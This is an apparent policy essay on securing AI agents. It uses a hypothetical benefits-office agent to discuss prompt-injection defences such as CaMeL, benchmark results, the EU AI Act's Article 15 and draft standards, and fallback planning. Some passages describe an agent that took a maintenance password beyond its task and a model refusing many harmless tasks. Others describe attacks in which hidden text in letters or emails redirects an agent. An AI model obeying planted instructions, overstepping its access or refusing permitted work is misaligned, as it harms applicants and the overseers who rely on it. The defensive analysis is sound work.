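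**An agent should plan its actions before it reads untrusted text.** Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that move towards this. In the strictest, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In a looser one, the model lists its steps before carrying them out, so a planted instruction cannot add a step, though it can still corrupt the content of one. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

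### CaMeL, and what it costs

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how it works. CaMeL uses two models, one for planning and one for reading. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program, but never receives untrusted text. The reading model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against the organisation's policies and allows or refuses the action.

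Suppose a clerk asks for the new address in a letter to be copied into the applicant's file. The program fetches the letter, has the reading model extract an address and writes the result to the address field. An order hidden in the letter to mark the income as verified does nothing, because no step in the program touches the income field. A false address hidden in the letter does get through, because the program handles it like any other address. To stop it, the office would need a policy that an address from a letter cannot take effect without confirmation.

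CaMeL applies such policies only when the program reaches the action in question, so a long job may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it runs. Their software turns the program into a map of possible paths and looks for any path that breaks a rule, such as changing bank details before a confirmation letter has gone out. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the planning model, which tries again. Because the map simplifies loops, the check can reject some safe plans.

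In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well CaMeL stops attacks, and its drawbacks, when several agents work together. They adapted AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks, so that a coordinating agent assigns work to specialist agents. Across five models, with 949 attack attempts on each, attackers succeeded 12.9% of the time against undefended agents and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL.

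The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent pasted text it had correctly treated as untrusted into its request to the next agent, which took the request as an instruction from its user. At the benefits office, this could happen if the agent that reads the post sent summaries to another agent that writes to landlords. After Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the agents a separate channel for untrusted values, no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

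CaMeL lowered agents' average completion rate on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, by 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The separate channel lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds that it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model foresaw the need.

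These tests ran without any of CaMeL's policies, so they show only what fixing the plan in advance achieves. Policies strict enough to catch a false address would probably block some further tasks, or at least take up some of the clerks' time.

### What the benefits office gives up

The office's agent has all three powers on Meta's list. It reads letters from strangers, opens confidential files and changes them. The office could remove the first power by accepting documents only from hospitals and employers it has verified, but most of the post comes from applicants. Without the second, the agent could not work on the case files. That leaves the third as the one to remove, so the agent may only propose changes, which a person or another system has to confirm.

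| What the office wanted | What the rules leave |
|---|---|
| Read dates, addresses and job changes out of letters | Kept, using a reading model without tools |
| Update addresses and employment status | The agent fills in a proposed change; a clerk or a letter to the old address confirms it |
| Mark income as verified | Lost to the agent; a clerk or a check against tax records does it |
| Follow up surprises, such as a letter that mentions a relative's claim | Lost, unless the plan allowed for it |
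| Keep free-text notes in the file for next time | Lost; the agent can enter only fixed codes |
| Answer applicants by email | The agent drafts and a clerk sends |
| "Clear the backlog by Friday" | Lost; clerks set specific tasks |

Removing free-text notes matters because they let a hidden instruction in one letter survive until the next. The last row also helps with the agent that took a maintenance password without an attacker's involvement, because a program with fixed steps has no step for looking through shared folders. However, Meta warns that its rule is not enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes, and the redesigned medical certificate would still lead to wrong dates in thousands of proposed changes.

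Taken literally, the six agencies' guidance is stricter than the table. It would rule out using an agent for this work at all, because medical certificates are sensitive and rent money is not low-risk. The guidance also suggests considering other ways to deal with repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. An online form with a box for the certificate's expiry date would do much of the agent's job without a language model.

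### Whether better models make the limits unnecessary

Newer models do resist attacks far better. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attackers succeeded 36.1% of the time against an undefended GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Developers are acting on such progress. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on several plans. Users in this mode no longer approve most actions one by one, and Willison took the change as a sign of great confidence.

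OpenAI makes the best argument for relying on improved defenses. It trained a model to attack its browser agent, using a simulator to test each attack, and then trained the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one attack, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI expects that finding such attacks before criminals do will make them steadily harder and more expensive to carry out.

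An attacker can keep trying. No successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, even for the same set of attacks. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, someone who sent a hundred letters would have about a one in three chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). Real attackers also adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks to suit the target, was more effective against a recent DeepSeek model than a fixed attack.

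Resisting attacks can also make a system less useful. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the adapted AgentDojo, possibly because the benchmark resembled a security test. In *AutoDojo*, a filter that blocked every fixed attack on the DeepSeek model also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

The case for limits still holds as models improve, but it applies to fewer uses. A model that is almost never tricked is good enough for sorting the post. A payment to a fraudster is harder to undo, and even with such a model, the number of successful attacks depends on how many people try. OpenAI still advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, check its requests for confirmation and avoid broad instructions. *AutoDojo* supports the last piece of advice. On its banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9%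 of the time when the user had specified the task fully, and 66.7% when the user had left the choice of action open.

### Whether a limited agent is still worth having

People buy agents because they can handle situations nobody planned for, and the design rules restrict that ability. Meta admits that some of the uses most in demand will not fit its rule easily, such as background tasks with nobody there to approve them.

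Better engineering can recover some of what is lost. Kim and colleagues built a command shell, the text interface through which agents run programs, that tracks where data came from. Anything derived from an untrusted source counts as untrusted, and anything derived from two confidential files may go only to people who can read both. The shell asks for approval only when an action would break one of these rules. On 17 office-type tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a loosely restricted system that asked about everything it could not guarantee to be safe, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. When the researchers ran it with no approvals, none of their 19 test attacks succeeded.

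This is a good trade-off for a programmer whose agent works mostly on the programmer's own files. It would help the benefits office less, because nearly every change its agent makes starts with a letter from outside, and the shell's rules would flag nearly all of those changes. But the office's work is repetitive enough that an agent limited as in the table above would still be useful for reading post. A general-purpose assistant that lost the same functions would have little left that customers would pay for, which may be why OpenAI has put so much effort into hardening the model.

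The six agencies can only advise, and existing law does not easily accommodate limits on what an AI system can reach. The EU's AI Act classifies systems largely by their intended use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear boundaries when it enters service and a fairly stable level of risk afterwards. An agent's risk can change as soon as someone connects it to a payments system, even if its documented intended use stays the same.

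## The view that robustness should be a legal requirement on the product

A benefits office that lets its AI agent only propose changes still has to trust the supplier on many points. The office doesn't know how well the agent handles a smudged scan, where its training data came from or how hard anyone tried to fool it before the sale. The EU treats this problem roughly as it treats the safety of lifts and medical devices. The maker must show that the product is fit for its purpose before selling it, and a public authority can order it off the market if the maker can't.

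The argument starts with how little the office can check. It can try the agent on a few hundred old letters, but these would almost certainly not contain the trigger for a planted backdoor, and it can't read a model made of millions of numbers. The joint guidelines from the UK and US cyber agencies gave developers the main responsibility for security for much the same reason. Applicants are worse off than the office because they did not choose the agent, have no contract with its maker, and can't take their claim to a rival benefits office. Voluntary guidance and careful purchasing protect them only as far as the office looks after their interests.

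Putting the duty on the maker is probably also cheaper overall. If forty offices buy the same agent, one thorough set of tests can replace forty superficial ones, and the maker is usually the only party that can retrain the model when a test finds a fault. Careful makers also benefit, because competitors can no longer undercut them by skipping the tests.

Since 1985, EU laws under the "New Approach" to product regulation have set out only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 in its reply to an inquiry into the AI standards. The AI Act uses this method, and Article 15 contains its essential requirements for robustness and cybersecurity.

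### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, which must meet the Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use or if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The duties in Article 15 fall on the provider, who develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The benefits office's provider is the company that sold it the agent. The office is the deployer because it uses the agent under its own authority.

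Evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits is on the list of high-risk uses. The provider might argue that its agent only performs a narrow procedural task, which Article 6 exempts. One example in the recitals is turning unstructured data into structured data, which fits copying an address out of a letter but does not fit marking somebody's income as verified well, so an agent that does both would probably count as high-risk.

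Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life cycle. Consistency matters for the redesigned medical certificate, because an agent that read every certificate correctly on the day of sale may no longer meet the requirement a year later.

Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, working with bodies such as metrology institutes, which specialise in measurement. The paragraph imposes no duty on providers. It suggests that legislators required an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness before anyone had agreed how to measure them.

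Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 extends this to the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. The office should therefore be able to read, before signing, how often the agent gets dates right on clean scans (say, 99.2% of the time) and on poor ones.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from its interactions with people or other systems. It suggests technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. A fail-safe for the benefits agent could be a rule that stops it and calls a clerk when a medical certificate seems to expire before its date of issue.

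Paragraph 4 also covers systems that keep learning after release. If the agent retrained every month on case files it had filled in, its March mistakes about one landlord's tenants would be in its April training data. Providers must eliminate such feedback loops or reduce the risk of them as far as possible.

Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For AI-specific vulnerabilities, they must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The list does not name prompt injection, but the paragraph almost certainly covers it, because a line hidden in a letter is an input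 designed to make the model make a mistake.

Like the recitals, Article 15 separates faults, covered in paragraph 4, from attackers, covered in paragraph 5. The redesigned certificate therefore falls under paragraph 4 and the letter with white text under paragraph 5. The agent that took a maintenance password to clear its backlog is harder to classify, because no third party was involved. A lawyer could call this a fault in the system and apply paragraph 4, but "errors, faults or inconsistencies" describes a misread date much better than it describes an agent that competently does something nobody wanted.

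### How a vague duty becomes checkable

The word "appropriate" is too vague for a provider to test a product against, so the EU uses harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk AI. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Seven Commission officials were registered with the committee in February 2026. They attend meetings and explain the law, but do not vote or draft.

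Once a standard is finished, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who then follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider can meet Article 15 in another way, but it must then describe its solution and justify it to any authority that asks.

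The European Commission uses a checklist to judge whether a standard's wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices, its tests are reproducible, and its requirements concern the product's design and properties rather than its maker's competence. It has already ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a basis for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because its concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. International management standards tend to define risk by its effect on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

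The next step is conformity assessment, which checks before sale that a system meets the requirements. For most of the listed uses, including public benefits, the provider does this alone, under a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Outside assessors are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products whose own safety laws already require them.

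This weakens the slogan that the maker must prove its product safe, since the maker of the benefits agent is the first to judge that proof. The law does require a written file, which an authority can demand, and sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for providers that fail in their duties. An applicant whose rent went to a fraudster could at least complain to an authority, which could then examine the file.

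### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

A provider may be able to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of those requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that the law covers counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the manufacturer's handling of vulnerabilities meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the declaration of conformity shows that the system has the level of protection Article 15 requires.

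The last condition prevents providers from using this to avoid Article 15. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning, so a provider cannot simply list its firewalls and encryption. The provider saves paperwork because one declaration can serve both laws, but the saving doesn't extend to robustness under paragraph 4 or to accuracy. An agent that the office accesses only as an online service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

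The two laws are less suited to weaknesses that have no fix. One essential requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act, where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes it applicable, is that products come to market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Prompt injection has no fix, and everybody who builds agents knows about it. A provider would presumably have to argue that its design leaves an attacker nothing worthwhile to exploit, for example because the model that reads the letters has no tools. The design limits favoured by David C and others would then become evidence of compliance, but this argument is untested, and a strict authority could read the requirement more literally.

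### Draft prEN 18282 at the benefits office

The draft standard for paragraph 5, prEN 18282 (May 2026), covers only AI-specific security. CEN-CENELEC leave servers, networks and ordinary software to existing standards, and intend providers to use the draft together with other standards for the AI Act. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), JTC 21 has prepared a technical report to explain how these standards fit together.

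Under the draft, a provider works through a series of steps, starting with the system's surroundings and ending with a file of evidence. The right-hand column shows what the provider of the benefits agent might write at each step.

| Step in the draft | A possible entry for the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Circumstances (clause 6) | The agent reads post from strangers and can change addresses. Assets to protect include the model, the sample letters and the case files |
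| Vulnerabilities (clause 7) | The model cannot reliably tell the office's instructions from text in a letter |
| Threats (clause 8) | A fraudster hides a false address in another person's medical certificate |
| Risks (clause 9) | The attack is cheap to try, and a successful one diverts somebody's rent |
| Measures (clause 10) | Keep tools away from the model that reads letters, flag invisible text, and confirm new addresses by writing to the old ones |
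| Tests (clause 11) | Testers who know the defences write hostile letters, and do so again after each change of model |
| Documentation (clause 12) | All of the above, with instructions telling the office which permissions not to give the agent |

The sequence is useful because separate subclauses link vulnerabilities to threats, and both to measures. An inspector who finds "flag invisible text" in the file can therefore ask which threat it addresses and whether anybody tested it. A supplier that tested only five well-known injection phrases would have to explain why those five matched the threats it had identified. The draft also has a subclause on what testers should assume an attacker knows. This improves on the ETSI standard, which requires testing but leaves its content largely open.

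The balance of the draft looks odd for an agent that reads letters. Its clause on measures has about eleven pages on the five categories that Article 15 names, but only about a page on generative models, which include language models. The draft does define direct and indirect prompt injection, and some of its measures against adversarial inputs should help against both. But the text seems to be based on the wording of a law that legislators conceived largely with classifiers in mind.

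The definitions of risk are also oddly inconsistent about whose loss counts. CEN-CENELEC take their general definition from the AI Act, as the probability and severity of harm. But a note to their separate definition of cybersecurity risk refers to harm "to an organization", a phrase from information security standards. If a false address diverted one tenant's rent, the provider would lose little and the office perhaps only slightly more. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly over its concept of risk, so the Commission's reviewers may well question this note too.

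The draft states that eliminating every cybersecurity risk is impossible, and it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. It also states that some techniques are immature or unavailable for certain kinds of system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures but must justify them in the technical documentation.

A clause like this is probably unavoidable. A standard that demanded complete resistance to prompt injection would effectively ban language models from high-risk uses, and one that prescribed today's best defence might be obsolete within a year. The clause could also help a provider that stops trying to harden the model and cuts the agent's permissions instead. The drawback is that the provider decides what is reasonably attainable, and under internal control, nobody outside the company has to read the justification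 before the product goes on sale.

CEN-CENELEC nevertheless promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The subclause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, and it is an open question whether any test of robustness against attack could justify a pass mark.

### Late standards and a later deadline

CEN and CENELEC missed both the original April 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards and the revised deadline of August 2025. For example, they were due to submit the cybersecurity draft for public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect comments and vote, by 27 August 2025, but did not submit it until 7 May 2026.

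The bodies had already tried to speed things up. In October 2025 they let small groups finish the delayed drafts and allowed a standard that passed its enquiry to skip the usual formal vote, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reported. The enquiry is therefore likely to be the decisive vote for prEN 18282. The German comment period closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of the draft. As of early December, there seems to be no public account of the enquiry's result. The catalogue entry forecast publication on 12 January 2027, a date that CEN-CENELEC set before the comments came in.

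By October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, was the only standard written for the Act's high-risk requirements to have appeared. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the two bodies approved it in June. The standard sets out how a provider should organise its work but does not specify how robust the product has to be. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed the standards on risk management, datasets, bias and cybersecurity as under development.

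Work on the robustness standard has fallen further behind. The original plan covered robustness in Part 2 of the prEN 18229 series, "Accuracy and robustness". JTC 21 then divided the series again, so that Part 1 now covers logging, Part 2 transparency, Part 3 human oversight, Part 4 accuracy and Part 5 robustness. DIN's project page for Part 5, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and listed no draft that month.

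The change has made some references to Part 2 confusing. DIN lists a draft of Part 2 under its old title but with an abstract about transparency. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, directs providers to Part 2 as the main reference for robustness, although the standard now covers a different subject.

Under the original timetable, Article 15 would have applied to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, when only one standard was ready and none covered robustness or cybersecurity. The EU avoided this with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as the benefits agent, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Commission had proposed that the article apply once standards and other support were available, and no later than these dates. The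 final law fixes the dates, so Article 15 will apply whether or not the standards exist.

Critics who find the Act too demanding were not impressed. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo had hoped for lighter duties on high-risk systems. Her paper *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that they only give Brussels more time. That may not be enough time for the robustness standard. The committee has sixteen months between the start of Part 5 and December 2027 to finish a draft, hold an enquiry and deal with the comments, after which the Commission must review the text and cite it. This is possible because the experts can reuse material from the old Part 2, but the cybersecurity draft will have taken eight months from enquiry to publication even if everything goes to plan.

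### Whether Article 15 is too vague

"Appropriate" could mean almost anything, and "as resilient as possible" sets no clear limit, because a provider can always run another test. Lawyers and engineers also use the central terms differently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis addressed partly to the people who write the standards, compares the provisions with machine-learning research to bridge that gap.

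Defenders of the Act reply that the vagueness is deliberate. They argue that a figure written into the law in 2024 would already look outdated, and that no single figure could suit both a benefits agent and the safety component of a lift. The law states the aim, and experts set out the details in standards, which they can revise without another vote in Parliament.

That answer holds only if the standards contain the detail, and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the planned ones do not. The paper holds that robustness has no meaning until someone states which aspect of performance should stay stable, what disturbances the system must withstand and where it will operate. For the benefits agent, these might be the share of dates it gets right, forms that change layout or arrive as bad scans, and an office with a three-week backlog. The JTC 21 standards are horizontal, meaning one text serves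 every sector. The paper proposes adding layers to them so that the choice of tests depends on the use, the data and the model.

The Commission has found some of the same faults. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found, among other problems, that the technical requirements were at the wrong level of detail. Under the Commission's checklist, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, which is hard to reconcile with a clause that lets providers justify alternatives to techniques they consider unattainable. The reviewers will have to either accept some discretion or send the cybersecurity standard back with less than a year before the law applies.

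A layered system of standards looks like the best answer, though it may take time. Nobody has finished the general standard on robustness, let alone a version for offices that process medical certificates. Until those standards exist, the duty in paragraph 4 is real but rather vague. Providers will have to choose their own tests and record their reasons, and they may not find out whether those tests are good enough until an authority makes its first decision.

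### Who writes the standards

Private committees define most of what Article 15 requires, and the public can't observe their work. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, described the bodies writing the AI standards as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Euronews (2025) reported that Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, objected to the decision to "delegate public policymaking on AI to a private body". He said standard setting was being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness, trustworthiness and bias.

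The group took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted public access to the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

The European Commission defended the system, arguing that it is reasonable for companies to take an active part because they are the main users of the standards and have much of the technical knowledge. It also cited a survey, begun in March 2025 by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. EU money supports groups that represent consumers, trade unions, small businesses and the environment. The consumer group ANEC, which receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds, has experts in every JTC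 21 working group.

Outsiders can't check whether the campaigners or the survey is closer to the truth. The Commission has no official figures, and the committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. A consultant who claimed to be independent but had an undisclosed client at a large technology company would count towards the survey's reassuring half.

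On secrecy, the Commission distinguishes finished standards from drafts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission replies that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing drafts and minutes would damage CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It adds that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and that Parliament and member states can formally object after a standard is cited. The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

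Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work, according to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). But she also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions, which do not bind the Commission. The Ombudsman announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

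The campaigners lost on the legal point, but they have a good case about the phrase "not reasonably attainable". If the Commission cites the cybersecurity standard with that wording, a benefits applicant will be able to read the phrase but not find out who asked for it or what the alternatives were. Making the standard more detailed to fix its vagueness would make this problem worse, because it would move more decisions from elected legislators to the committee, including how often an agent may be fooled before its maker has to act.

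Article 41 of the AI Act offers a more public route. If the standards bodies deliver nothing, or something inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by the delay, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its review.

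## The view that the service must survive when the AI fails

A benefits agent could meet every requirement of Article 15 and still stop working because its supplier released a bad update or went bankrupt. Financial supervisors and specialists in infrastructure such as power and water assume that such failures will happen eventually. They care less about how good the agent is than about whether applicants still get their rent money the week it fails.

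Testing can make failure rarer but cannot rule it out, and some failures have nothing to do with the model. A plan for working without the agent helps whatever the cause, so staff can use it before they know whether the problem is an attack or a fault. Recovery is also much easier to measure than robustness. The office can switch the agent off on a quiet day and time how long payments take to return to normal, whereas no tester can list every hostile letter that might arrive.

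UK financial regulators have built rules on this idea. Since March 2022, banks and insurers have had to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each one, meaning the greatest disruption that an organisation or its supervisor will accept, often stated as a length of time. Since March 2025, these firms have also had to be able to stay within their tolerances during "severe but plausible" disruptions. PCAST, a council that advises the US president on science, made a similar proposal for infrastructure, recommending "minimum viable delivery objectives" for services that people use every day.

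The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) considers whether AI calls for harsher assumptions in such plans. The authority supervises firms in Dubai's international financial centre, and it published the paper for discussion, not as policy. It regards existing resilience frameworks as still relevant, but names four things that AI puts under pressure:

- speed, or whether a firm can fix a weakness before an attacker uses it
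- reach, or whether it understands what its suppliers themselves depend on
- authority, or whether it controls the outcomes of an agent's work as well as the actions it permits
- trust, or whether it has a reliable basis for carrying on and recovering

On the first of these, the authority cites similar work by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That work is about how advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk.

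### Power, water and the people who can still step in

An AI failure can do more harm when the AI controls machinery. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of critical infrastructure in the US, note that a failed model at a bank might cause an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed control system at a water utility might cut off the water supply. AI and the power grid also depend on each other, because AI helps to manage the grid and its data centres draw power from it. Pendleton et al. add that as AI displaces workers, fewer people will be able to intervene in time or reverse course.

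Their remedy is to apply established practices for bringing risky technology into critical systems, and to do it now. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting attacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think the current rush of investment in AI can pay for resilience measures, but that changes will become prohibitively expensive once the technology is embedded. The point about timing is especially persuasive for staffing, since an office can keep experienced clerks far more easily than it can recruit and train replacements.

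The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, calls for US policy on AI security to make operational resilience a central objective. OT is operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The coalition held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, covering basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences for industrial systems, and resilience during disruption. It represents security companies, which have an obvious interest in the first two. The coalition worries mainly about attackers who use AI, rather than failures of a utility's own AI, but a utility that can still run its pumps by hand is better protected against both.

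A fallback also depends on somebody noticing that the AI has gone wrong. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) warned that industrial companies were adopting AI faster than they were extending security monitoring to the systems that run their plants. Lee heads Dragos, which sells such monitoring. Government agencies share some of the concern. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published principles for AI in operational technology, telling operators to keep humans overseeing the AI and to include it in their incident response plans.

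### An impact tolerance for the benefits office

The method starts by identifying the service, which at the benefits office is paying the right people the right amount on the day it is due. Running the AI agent is not the service, because no applicant would miss the agent if the money still came.

The office then maps what the payments depend on, starting with the obvious entries, which are the case files, the payment system, the post room and the clerks. The agent also depends on its supplier, on a cloud company that runs the model, and probably on a separate company that developed it. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, encourages firms to ask whether they can see enough of the assets, dependencies and suppliers behind their important services. The Dubai Financial Services Authority warns that a varied set of direct suppliers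 can hide reliance on the same infrastructure and models. If the benefits office bought a second agent as a backup, both agents might therefore stop at the same time.

Next comes the tolerance. A reasonable one for the office might have three limits:

- no payment goes out more than one working day late
- no urgent change, such as a lost job or an eviction, waits more than three working days
- no other letter waits more than 20 working days

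These figures are illustrative. A real office should start from how long a household can manage without the money rather than how long the IT department needs for repairs.

### Thirteen people who can do it by hand

Part of the fallback needs hardly any staff. If the agent fails, the office can pay everyone the same amount as last month and correct the differences later, which overcomes the first limit. It will overpay some people and may have to ask for the money back. It will also underpay anyone who has just lost a job, so clerks still have to handle the urgent letters.

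Suppose 1,200 letters arrive each working day, 180 of them urgent. A clerk working by hand needs 12 minutes per letter and has six hours a day for the task, so can process 30 letters a day. The office loses the first day while managers work out what has happened and call people in.

| Work without the agent | Calculation | Clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the post | 1,200 letters × 30 seconds = 10 hours a day | 2 |
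| Handle urgent changes | 180 letters × 12 minutes = 36 hours a day | 6 |
| Clear the first day's 180 urgent letters | 60 extra letters a day for three days | 2 |
| Total on duty | | 10 |
| Total trained, if a fifth are away | 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 | 13 |

The office may not have 13 such people. If the agent only proposes changes and a clerk takes two minutes to confirm each one, a normal day's work takes 40 staff hours, which requires about seven clerks. The other six would have to come from the phones or the interview desks, and would need to know how to read a medical certificate.

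In a severe but plausible test, the agent would fail for two weeks just as a large local employer closes. Urgent letters double to 360 a day, while the eight clerks assigned to them can handle 240. The first day leaves 360 letters waiting and each later day adds 120, so after three days of working by hand the backlog reaches 720. Clearing that many takes three days, so any letter that arrives afterwards will break the second limit. Four more clerks would hold the wait at about a day. The office could arrange to borrow them from a neighbouring office, if that office does not use the same agent.

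The calculation also shows that the fallback can last four weeks. About a thousand ordinary letters pile up every day, and after four weeks the oldest will have reached the third limit. By then the office needs a working agent, a replacement product or roughly 40 clerks, enough to do everything by hand. A contract that allows six months for moving to another supplier would therefore be of little use in an emergency.

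### Getting back to normal

Rehearsals should include the return to normal, which can do as much damage as the failure. When the agent stops, some letters will be only partly processed. It may have proposed a change that nobody confirmed, or drafted a reply about an update that never reached the file. Clerks will have changed other files by hand while it was down. If the agent restarts with its old queue, it could propose replacing a new address with the old one.

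To prevent this, the post room can number each letter and record whether anyone has finished with it. Before restarting the agent, staff compare the letters received with the changes made and the payments sent, and return only unfinished letters to the queue. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to make such checks, including reconciliations, when recovering from an incident.

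After an attack, the office also has to decide which records to trust. If a fraudster began planting false addresses three weeks ago, yesterday's backup will contain them, and restoring a month-old backup would erase thousands of genuine changes. The Dubai Financial Services Authority calls the proper goal "trusted recovery", in which an institution restores its critical operations with confidence in its identities, systems, data and transaction records. For the benefits office, this means keeping the original letters and a log of every change somewhere the agent cannot edit them.

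### Suppliers under DORA and the UK regime

A benefits office can rehearse its own part of the plan but can't make a cloud company rehearse. Banks have the same problem. Outside suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures recorded in the first annual report on incidents under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

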